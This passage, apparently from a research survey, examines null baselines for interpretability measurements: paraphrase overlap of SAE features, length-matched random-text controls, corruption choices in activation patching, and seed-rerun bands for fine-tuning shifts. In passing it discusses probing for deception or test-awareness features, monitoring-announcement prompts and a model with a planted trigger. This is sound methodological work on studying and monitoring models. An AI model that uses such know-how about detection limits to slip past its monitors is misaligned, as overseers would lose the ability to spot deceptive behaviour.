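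Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. It was told to keep names, numbers and the strength of each claim, so that "may" would not become "will". Karne discarded candidates that scored below 0.80 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and two native speakers per language checked the rest. The speakers found errors that the automatic filter had missed. They corrected 12 of the 300 English paraphrases, 11 of them because the meaning had changed. In Serbian, 74 of the 300 had a meaning error.

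Karne then ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and compared the sets of active features at the last token in every layer. The overlaps below are averages over the layers. The last column is a conversion that assumes each text has 15 active features.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 12.7 |
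| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 11.6 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3.5 |

If two sets of n features share s of them, their Jaccard overlap is J = s/(2n − s), so s = 2nJ/(1 + J). For the paraphrases, n = 15 and J = 0.63, which gives s = 30 × 0.63/1.63 = 11.6. A typical pair therefore shares 11 or 12 features, and the other 3 or 4 are replaced. A prompt edit that replaced 5 of 15 active features in this model would have changed only slightly more than an average rewording does.

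Whether "slightly more" is unusual depends on how much rewordings differ from one another, which can't be determined from an average. If individual overlaps had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of 300 sentences would run from about 0.61 to 0.65, but the middle 95% of individual pairs would run from about 0.34 to 0.92. The second range is the relevant one for a claim about a single prompt, and an overlap of 0.50 is well inside it, despite being far outside the first. Karne made only one paraphrase per sentence, so we can't tell from the data how much the overlap varies among rewordings of the same sentence.

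Features that track content might be more stable than the rest. Karne found that features whose labels describe a topic or meaning failed to fire on the English paraphrase 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53. For comparison, an overlap of 0.63 means that about 23% of features drop out. However, Karne had selected these features because they fired on both the English original and a Russian translation of the English paraphrase, so the lower rates partly reflect the selection.

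### Choosing a floor for the overlap

The overlap for unrelated texts, 0.13, is far above what random sets of features would give. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, put the chance level at about 0.001 for sets of 32 features drawn from a dictionary of 32,768. Each feature in one set has roughly a 0.1% chance of being in the other, so two random sets share 0.03 features on average. For 15 features out of Gemma's 16,384, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 0.0005.

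The gap exists because features don't fire at random. Some presumably respond to things most written sentences share, such as coming to an end. If three of the 15 features fired on every sentence and the others never matched, the overlap would be 3/27, or 0.11. With four, it would be 0.15. Almost any two texts would overlap far more than chance predicts, so exceeding chance shows very little. Unrelated sentences are a fairer baseline because their overlap includes the features that fire on nearly everything.

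The floor also affects how large a shift seems. Suppose an edit lowers the overlap to 0.38. That is half of the way from the paraphrase level of 0.63 to a floor of 0.13, but 40% of the way to a floor of zero. Karne did not report a floor for the wording test, only the ceiling of 1.0 for identical texts. The 0.13 comes from pairing an English sentence with a Russian one, and it is probably too low for judging English rewordings. Two unrelated English sentences would probably overlap more because they share a language and a script. If the right floor were 0.25, the same edit would have gone two-thirds of the way.

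These values apply to one model and one way of extracting features. Taking the maximum over all tokens instead of using the last one raised the overlaps close to 1.0, and averaging over tokens gave erratic results from layer to layer. Only the last token cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones. A dictionary 16 times as wide lowered all the overlaps but kept their order. In Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs trained by a different method, the overlap between scripts fell from 0.73 to 0.48, and the overlap between wordings was between 0.4 and 0.6. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be below average for a rewording in Gemma but ordinary in Llama. Researchers have to measure rewordings with their own model, dictionary and token position instead of using 0.63 as a threshold.

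### Why rare features drop out

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied why features disappear when the meaning stays the same. In the TopK SAEs they examined, a feature just above the top-k cutoff can drop out because its own score falls slightly or because another feature's score rises.

One study measured sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on the original text is still active on a paraphrase. In SAEs for GPT-2, common features (those active at least half of the time) had a sensitivity between 0.96 and 1.00. For rare features (those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time), sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have meant choosing the one with the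 least stable rare features.

A feature's distance from the cutoff predicted whether it would drop out under paraphrase. Of the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest away. In one case, a feature fell from 128th, the last rank within the cutoff, to 155th, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's content.

Rare features are often the interesting ones in safety work. A feature for deception or for being tested would probably be inactive on most ordinary text, so it would be among the features that paraphrasing disturbs most. Its appearance on one prompt but not another is weak evidence unless it was well above the cutoff or appears consistently across rewordings. A report can easily list each active feature's distance from the cutoff.

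It is less clear how far this applies to other dictionaries. Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text, and found rare-feature sensitivity of 0.93 to 0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 0.65 to 0.67 in Gemma-2-9B. Karne's SAEs for Gemma-3-27B use a separate threshold for each feature instead of a ranking. At layer 31, only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their threshold, and a typical active feature was 67% above its threshold. Near misses therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the 23% that drop out.

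### Rewordings that move activations more than a change of meaning

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to measure how strongly the activations at each pair of token positions vary together. In the late layers, rewrites that preserved the meaning changed this pattern a great deal, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

The result was different in a second experiment, where both edits kept the number of tokens the same. In one prompt, Alice is left of Bob and the question is who is on the left. Changing "left of" to "right of" altered the late-layer pattern more than renaming the pair Clara and David. This held in 30 sets of prompts for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the movement in the first experiment may therefore have come from token counts and layout. But the second experiment's measure treats the correct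 answer differently from the wrong one. Reversing the relation makes Bob the correct answer, so the measure would change even if the activations stayed the same.

Eliasof also tracked how many directions the same activations spread over at each layer, and rewording hardly changed this. With a shorter or wordier question template, the spread was narrowest at the same layer as before, and its profile across layers had a correlation of about 0.999 with the original. A paraphrase baseline for one quantity is therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same layers.

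Mei and Ma compared six ways of changing a prompt, using 1,000 prompts and 27 public SAEs for eight models. Their examples start from the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

| Change | Example | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 0.78 |
| Adding punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Adding an instruction | A request to restate and answer | 0.39 |
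| Adding an irrelevant sentence | A remark about an office window | 0.38 |
| Adding a format label | "Prompt:" in front of the sentence | 0.38 |
| Adding a distraction | A note about bicycles, to be ignored | 0.36 |

Punctuation edits replaced more features on average than new words did, even though the comma changes nothing of substance and replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets. This shows that an edit's effect on meaning is a poor guide to its effect on the active features. The edits were not matched in size, so a comma may not generally matter more than a name.

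The larger difference is between editing the text and adding to it. Adding text lowered the overlap to between 0.36 and 0.39, even though Mei and Ma read the activation at the same unchanged phrase. In Pythia-70M, blocking attention to the added sentences removed more than 90% of the response, so most of the change came from the new text.

These shifts also tended to go in a consistent direction. Mei and Ma selected features that moved consistently under one set of variants, then tested them on other variants. The features moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen sets of the same size. Averaging over many prompts therefore won't remove the effect of a format. If every deceptive prompt in a dataset uses a template that the honest prompts lack, the difference-in-means direction will include the template's effect. The same six kinds of change also altered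 between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions in two classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless requests.

### Testing whether a shift survives rewording

Researchers can use paraphrases to test whether a shift is larger than one caused by rewording. They can also reword the prompt under study and check whether the same shift recurs, which Yang and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own method.

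*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted a transformation from the activations under one prompt to those under a reworded version of a second prompt. It then tested the transformation on new texts, against the activations under the second prompt's original wording. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the transformation performed similarly to one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, which also processes images, this was true mainly in the deeper layers. Most of the change in activations between the two prompts seems to have come from what they asked for rather than their wording.

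A shift can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose rewording moves an activation by 10 units in a different direction each time, while the concept under study moves it by 3 units in the same direction each time. On a single prompt, the concept's shift is well below the baseline. Averaged over 100 prompts, the rewording shifts mostly cancel, leaving about 1 unit, while the concept's shift is still 3 units. Similarly, when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias using a test that took direction into account, even though the effect was small.

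### Whether any paraphrase is neutral

A critic could object that rewording a prompt always changes its meaning. "Please confirm the figures" and "Confirm the figures now" are requests for the same thing, but the second is more urgent. In a study of how models react to pressure, urgency is the variable of interest, so paraphrases that differ in urgency don't belong in the baseline. With enough of them, the baseline would contain the effect the researchers want to detect, and they would wrongly conclude that pressure does nothing.

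In Karne's checks, native speakers rejected paraphrases that changed a number, a name or the certainty of a claim, and accepted mild changes in formality if the text sounded natural. This definition of unchanged meaning suits a study of factual content, but the same paraphrases would make a poor baseline for a study of politeness or personas. Huang and colleagues note that some rare features may encode word choice or sentence structure, and such a feature is working correctly when it switches off under a paraphrase.

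A baseline only has to be neutral about the claim being tested, although the objection is right that no paraphrase is neutral for every purpose. Researchers can write down the property they are studying, hold it fixed in all the rewordings, and let everything else vary. For the pressure study, they could write ten urgent versions of a request and ten calm ones. The distances between activations for two urgent versions, or for two calm ones, show the effect of wording. If the distances between urgent and calm versions are no larger, that measure has not detected a separate effect of urgency. The people who check the paraphrases should rate urgency as well as meaning.

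Rewording works less well when the property is hard to separate from particular words. Ten different announcements of a safety test, for example, may all have to use "test", "evaluation" or a close synonym. Those words could then be causing the shift, and more rewordings would not rule that out. A better comparison would be sentences that use the same words without announcing a test of the model, such as one about a school evaluation.

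### When the baseline is too strict or too lenient

A paraphrase baseline is too strict when the rewordings change much more text than the edit under study. If a study replaces one word and the baseline rewrites whole sentences, a real effect can easily fall below the baseline. Researchers can fix this by changing the same share of tokens in the paraphrases as in the edit. The baseline is also too strict when the paraphrases vary the property under study. It can be too strict for a third reason, which is that researchers expect a small effect that is always in the same direction but measure only the total size of the shift. They should then compare projections onto that direction, which they need to fix in advance or estimate from separate prompts.

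A paraphrase baseline is too lenient when the edit under study adds text. Many safety experiments insert a sentence, such as a statement that the conversation is being monitored, and compare the activations with and without it. Mei and Ma's results suggest that even an irrelevant sentence would replace more features than most rewordings do, so almost any insertion could exceed that baseline. For these experiments, the baseline should instead come from other insertions of the same length.

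Paraphrases that vary too little have the same effect. A language model produces small null shifts if it only swaps in a few synonyms or rewrites every text in the same style, and users vary their phrasing much more than that. If a monitoring tool has to work in several languages, its baseline should also include translations, and Karne's overlap of 0.50 between Serbian and Russian is then more relevant than 0.63.

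Even a well-built paraphrase baseline can show only whether a shift exceeds ordinary variation, which is the first of the three questions. The activations for a prompt about committing fraud will differ from those for a prompt about baking bread by more than any rewording of either would cause, but the difference may have nothing to do with deception.

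## Studies that replace text with random or length-matched text

Rewordings are too lenient a baseline for a sentence inserted into a prompt, so researchers have to measure the null shifts using other text of the same length. They have three main options.

Suppose a study inserts "A safety team will review your answer on Monday." Random token substitution replaces the sentence with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, such as "harbour ing 47 verify ox lamp beneath TCP pale". Length-matched random text is ordinary writing on an arbitrary subject, trimmed to the same number of tokens, such as "The ferry to the island leaves twice on Sunday." The third option suits studies that change a single word, such as "safety" to "sales". The control keeps "safety" and changes a word irrelevant to the claim, such as "Monday" to "Friday".

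| Control | What it holds fixed | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Number of tokens | Grammar, word frequency, whether the text resembles language at all |
| Random text of equal length | Number of tokens, ordinary grammar | Topic, tone and format |
| Edit to an irrelevant word | Everything except one word | The word's role in the sentence and its distance from the token where researchers read the activation |

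Length here means the number of tokens, and a rare word can take up several. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit for finding, evaluating and applying circuits, the sets of components behind a model's behaviours. One of the toolkit's packages can alter a prompt by swapping a word for another of the same part of speech and checking that the new word is also a single token. The package does this for edits that change the correct answer, but the same checks work for irrelevant words.

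### Random text in place of worked examples

The most direct use of random text comes from research on few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before a question. The examples sometimes make a model less accurate. One explanation is that they push its activations away from the right answer, and that larger shifts do more harm. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models with two Ukrainian tasks, sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and 196 court decisions into seven outcomes.

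The prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without. To separate the effect of length, Ovcharov ran the news task a third time with random text of the same length in place of the examples. This gave three activations at the position where the model classifies the text: **h**₀ without examples, **h**ₑ with examples and **h**ᵣ with random text. The paper defines:

total shift = 1 − cos(**h**₀, **h**ₑ)

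random-text shift = 1 − cos(**h**₀, **h**ᵣ)

content delta = total shift − random-text shift

The table gives the results for all 12 models. The shares are recalculations from the published shifts.

| Model | Total shift | Random-text shift | Random text as share of total | Change in news accuracy with examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 79% | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 61% | Invalid answers |
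| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 33% | +37.3 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 31% | +29.4 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 23% | +26.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 21% | +26.0 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 20% | Invalid answers |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 16% | +35.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 13% | +2.5 |
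| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 11% | +14.7 |

Llama, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 have almost the same total shift, but the random-text control separates Llama from the other two. Random text alone produces 79% of the shift in Llama and about a third in Qwen3 8B and Falcon3.

The paper's abstract attributes 40–79% of the shift to length, but random text accounts for more than 40% of the shift in only three of the 12 models. The median is about 22%.

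Even these shares are hard to interpret, because subtracting one cosine distance from another doesn't split a shift into parts. Llama's distances of 0.319 and 0.252 correspond to rotations of about 47° and 42°. The activations for examples and for random text could therefore be anywhere from about 5° apart, if both rotations went the same way, to about 89° apart, if they went in opposite directions. The content delta is 0.067 in both cases, though at 5° the examples would have added very little. The shares also depend on the unit. In degrees, random text accounts for 36% of Granite's rotation instead of 14%. A better measure would be the cosine distance between the two activations, 1 − cos(**h**ₑ, **h**ᵣ), which needs no extra runs of the model.

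Ovcharov also reports that models with a larger content delta gained more from the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.043). The total shift had a correlation of 0.20 with the gain, and Ovcharov concludes that the control reverses the picture. But both correlations are positive, so the direction of the relationship did not change. The comparison also mixes two kinds of correlation. Recalculated from the published table, the rank correlation is 0.42 for the total shift and 0.65 for the content delta. The linear correlations barely differ, at 0.37 and 0.42 respectively.

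The correlation of 0.65 is based on the ten models that gave valid answers, three of which are from the Qwen3 family. The paper reports that leaving out Granite lowers it to 0.50, but calculating it from the published numbers gives 0.86. The correlation depends much more on Qwen3 32B, Gemma and Llama, which have the three smallest content deltas and gained the least. Without these three, the rank correlation is about zero. On the court decisions, the correlation for all ten models was 0.59 and not significant (p = 0.074).

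A final experiment tested whether the examples harm Llama, but it provides little evidence that they do. Llama gave correct answers for 119 of 204 texts (58.3%) without examples and 114 (55.9%) with them, a drop of five texts. When Ovcharov blocked attention from the last token to the examples, the count rose to 121 (59.3%), only two more than without examples. The block was also incomplete, because other tokens could still attend to the examples and pass information to the last token.

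### Replacements that resemble the original

Random text differs from worked examples in more than length, as Ovcharov acknowledges. Its words have different frequencies, it lacks the examples' sentence structure, and it doesn't show the model what an answer should look like. The lack of sample answers could matter a lot for Mistral 7B, which scored 6.9% without examples, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Part of Mistral's content delta may therefore come from learning how to answer, and examples from an unrelated task could have taught it that too.

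*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses several finer controls, including examples from a different part of the same task, examples without the question text, and examples with shuffled labels. When Qwen3-VL 32B counted objects in pictures, the first two controls produced part of the improvement seen with standard examples. The study measured accuracy, but researchers could compare activations in the same way. For example, the distance between the activations for correct and shuffled labels would show the effect of the labels with the format held constant.

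Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used fluent text as a control for a shift in SAE features. They studied whether models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support, such as a link between two ambiguous events. Adding a prompt reminder that discouraged unsupported conclusions increased the activity of features linked to analysis and causal reasoning, and reduced that of features for details of the scenario.

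The reminder also made the prompt longer, and length affects measures of a feature's activity. The sum of a feature's activations over all tokens tends to grow with length, while the average can shrink. If the activations sum to 30 over 100 tokens, the average is 0.30. Adding 50 tokens where the feature is inactive lowers the average to 0.20, even if nothing else has changed. Mai and colleagues therefore tried a placeholder of about the same length, which asked the model to read carefully, follow the rating scale and justify its rating. Both additions changed features related to instructions, but only the original reminder produced both the larger rise in analytical features and the fall in scenario features.

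Length and the presence of an instruction therefore can't explain the whole result, but the reminder's vocabulary might. The averages included the reminder's tokens, so features that respond to words about evidence and causes could have become more active because those words were in the prompt. Measuring the features only at tokens that both prompts share would reduce this problem, although attention can still carry information from the reminder to those tokens.

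A control can also be so close to the original that it leaves the cause in place. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model with a planted trigger, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. As a control, they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, which keeps the length but breaks up the words. With the real trigger, individual attention heads in the early layers accounted for up to 2–3% of the switch to French. With the shuffled tokens, all 128 tested heads had effects close to zero.

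Rearranging the three whole words would have been a poor control. Four of the five possible rearrangements still triggered French about 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. Null shifts measured with shuffled words would therefore have included the effect under study. Kulumba and colleagues could check this easily because the change of language is visible in the output. It is harder to confirm that a control has removed a property such as test awareness.

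### Corrupted prompts in activation patching

Activation patching, a method for finding which components produce a behaviour, involves a similar choice. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted version. They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the component carries some of the information that the corruption removed.

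Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the landmark named in the prompt with a similar one, such as the Colosseum, and the other adds Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve, to the embeddings of the landmark's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as a sign that the model recalls facts there, but it almost disappeared with a plausible replacement. Across the settings they tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic problems in another model, however, the replacement gave the sharper peak.

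Patching and adding noise give different results partly because they remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves the prompt about a famous landmark in a European city, so patching can detect only components that distinguish the two landmarks. Adding noise can also remove the information that the prompt is about a landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts would miss a component that represents only that the answer is a country.

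Noise can also break the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads still attended to the right answer, which was now "John". With noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered all of the lost performance after the name replacement but only about half after noise.

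Zhang and Nanda recommended plausible replacements wherever possible, and by 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had largely stopped using Gaussian noise. They warned that the success of adding noise depends heavily on the noise level, because with slightly less noise the model may still give the right answer. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried nine noise levels between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 small. The set of components that appeared important changed with the noise level, and the set's relative variability peaked at around 0.2. They recommend reporting results for a range of levels.

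Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, offer a more general explanation of why large corruptions cause trouble. One can patch in two directions, by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run or a corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose that an output of 1 requires two components to have clean activations, and that the output is otherwise 0. Corrupting either one in the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each looks essential. Restoring either one in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so each looks irrelevant. The difference between the two estimates is an interaction effect, and its maximum size is proportional to

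(change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it)

A prompt edit that doubles both changes therefore raises this limit fourfold, if the model's response is equally curved over the larger range. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of attention heads from the two directions correlated at 0.996 when the edit switched one noun between singular and plural, 0.919 when it swapped two names, and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. For this last edit, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

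The choice of corruption doesn't always change the conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the input to protein sequence models. The choice had more effect on how many components the analysis selected than on which mechanism it found. Repeating an analysis with a second plausible corruption would show whether the same holds for a particular language model.

A patched activation can be unnatural even when both prompts are natural. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They tested three common kinds of intervention, and in each case the altered activations were further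 from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

A small distance from natural activations isn't enough to show that an intervention succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so any successful intervention that relied on one had worked for the wrong reason. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these cases, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The problem may be rare in unmodified models, since successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia models almost never relied on unusual activity of this kind.

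### When random tokens set the wrong bar

Random tokens have much the same weakness as Gaussian noise, because models rarely see such text in training. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how different models distribute their attention over the same text. Among models that share Pythia's tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The exact gaps are uncertain because the scrambled texts covered fewer characters, but the models clearly agreed less on shuffled words than on real text.

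Scrambling also does more than remove content from the activations. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how many dimensions the activations of a prompt's tokens occupy, and found that shuffling the tokens raised this number on average across 2,244 prompts. Earlier research that compared the last tokens of many prompts found the opposite. A random-token baseline may therefore be high for one measure and low for another.

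When measuring a total shift, comparing against random tokens is likely to set the threshold for "large" too high. Suppose a sentence announcing a safety test shifts the activation by 0.18, irrelevant sentences of the same length shift it by about 0.10, and random tokens shift it by 0.25. The announcement's shift looks unremarkable next to that of random tokens, even though it is about 1.8 times that of the irrelevant sentences. The 0.25 includes the effect of gibberish, which has nothing to do with length and is absent from the prompt under study.

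Subtracting the random-token shift doesn't solve the problem, because large shifts may not simply add. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They then moved the activation in steps from its value on the clean prompt to that on the damaged one. A quarter of the way along, a linear prediction of the effect on the output was accurate. At the end, the prediction error in the final layer was six to eight times larger when the damage had led to a wrong answer than when the model still answered correctly.

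A random-text baseline can also be too low. Random tokens may barely move a model's activations because they are gibberish, and then almost any readable text will seem to have a special effect. This might be why Granite's random-text shift was only 0.087. Without a control that uses unrelated but well-formed examples, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 0.523 came from the examples' content.

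For an inserted sentence, a better baseline would use at least 19 irrelevant sentences of the same length, inserted at the same place with the same punctuation. Activations would be read at a later token that every version shares. If the sentence gives an instruction, the controls should too. Random tokens are still useful as an additional comparison. If they and the ordinary sentences produce similar shifts, length or position probably accounts for much of the movement. A large gap means the model responds differently to text that isn't language.

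## Studies that repeat the training run with a new seed

Claims about fine-tuning need another kind of null baseline, because the prompts stay the same and the model changes. A typical study runs a base model and one fine-tuned version of it on the same texts, and attributes the difference in their activations to the training recipe (the data, the method and the settings). But training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of newly added weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed sets these choices, and a second run with another seed ends with different weights. The shift therefore has two parts:

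shift from the base = effect common to all runs of the recipe + effect particular to this run

The change measured in a single fine-tuned model combines the effect of the training method and data with the effect of the random seed. That measurement is enough to support a claim about this one model, such as that its activations on medical questions have changed. A claim about what reinforcement learning or a certain dataset does to models concerns only the first effect, and researchers can separate it from the second only by repeating the training with new seeds.

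Changing only the training seed can change results substantially. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain. The language of the reasoning hardly varied, and the typical trace was entirely Greek in all three runs. How much reruns differ depends on what is measured, so each measure needs its own baseline.

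### The co-activation graph and the rerun band

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to a model's internal features in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, to write correctly formatted requests to software tools. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, on a dataset of 900 examples. Each run lasted 29 steps and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here equal to 0.37% of the model.

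For every model, they built a feature co-activation graph, which records which SAE features tend to be active together at two layers:

1. Run the model on 500 passages of general text and record the residual stream at the last token, at layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert each activation into SAE features, using dictionaries trained only on the base model. At each layer, 50 of the 32,768 features are active.
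3. Multiply the strength of each active feature at layer 14 by the strength of each one at layer 22, which gives up to 2,500 products per passage, and keep the largest 2,000.
4. Average the products for each pair of features over all passages, and keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages. These pairs are the edges of the graph.

The distance between two models is one minus the Jaccard overlap of their edges. If x of the 10,000 edges differ, the distance is 2x/(10,000 + x).

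Chen and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with four seeds and measured the distance between each pair of reruns. These six distances, the rerun band, ranged from 0.034 to 0.038, or 175 to 194 differing edges. The distances from the base to the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.062, or 294 to 317 edges. All five fine-tuned models (the four reruns and an earlier run) were further from the base than any two reruns were from each other. But a researcher with only one fine-tuned model would have seen a shift of about 300 edges without knowing that a second run of the recipe would differ from the first by almost 200.

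The paper describes the earlier run's shift as 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Those distances barely varied (their standard deviation was 0.0014), so the shift is only about 1.7 times their average.

The shift also showed up along random directions, so the result didn't depend on the trained dictionary. It didn't depend on counting edges either. In a later test with 20 reruns, every fine-tuned model was outside the band on all five measures tried, including linear CKA and the plain distance between activations.

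### Results for other models and training methods

The same procedure gave a similar result for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different family. The smallest shift from the base model was 1.7 times the largest distance between reruns. The other methods' results were much less clear.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Models outside the band |
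|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference, Qwen, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference, Qwen, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference, Qwen, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

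The preference runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Their distances from the base were at the edge of the band, so the number of models outside it depended on tiny differences. Training for five times as many steps raised the average distance only from 0.033 to 0.034, while the number of models outside the band went from three to one and back to three.

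After 29 steps, all four supervised reruns were further from the base than all four preference runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put one group entirely above the other, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03. This shows that the two recipes differ, but not why. The supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which could account for some of the gap.

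The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, a method that rewards correct answers, for 100 to 300 steps. None was outside the band, although accuracy on new tool-use tasks rose from 53% to about 89%. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 11 points, which could have been chance on a test of 100 questions. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that reinforcement learning changed behaviour without changing the activations, because they measured accuracy on tool-use tasks and activations on general text. When they used tool-use prompts for both, the distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much, and even the supervised shift no longer stood out.

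The band also has to come from reruns of the recipe under study. When Chen and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning on all the weights instead of using LoRA, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and their distance from the base model was 0.308 to 0.319. The LoRA shift of about 0.06 would have seemed negligible against that band. The reinforcement learning band has a similar problem, because its runs differed in length and one used a different reward. These differences probably widened the band, which makes it easier for a shift to fall inside it.

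### Why k reruns give at best p = 1/(k + 1)

The number of reruns limits how much statistical support a rerun band can provide, however large the shift is. Chen and colleagues prove this by assuming that if fine-tuning changes a model no more than rerunning the recipe does, the base is statistically just one more run. The k reruns and the base are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change any probability.

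In the supervised experiment, the base model was farther from every other model than any two of the others were from each other.

Two models can't both be the odd one out. If A and B both were, the distance from A to any third model, C, would have to be larger than the distance from B to C, because A is the odd one out, and also smaller, because B is.

So at most one of the k + 1 models is the odd one out, and under exchangeability each has the same chance of being it. These equal chances add up to at most 1, so the chance that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

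The limit doesn't depend on the size of the gap. With four reruns, it is 1/5, or 0.2, whether the base is twice as far from the reruns as they are from each other or a thousand times as far. Counting pairs of reruns doesn't lower the limit either. Four reruns give six distances, and treating those as six null values in the usual p-value formula would give 1/7, but they come from only four independent runs. If a study finds only one particular fine-tuned model outside the band, instead of all k, the limit is weaker, at 1/k.

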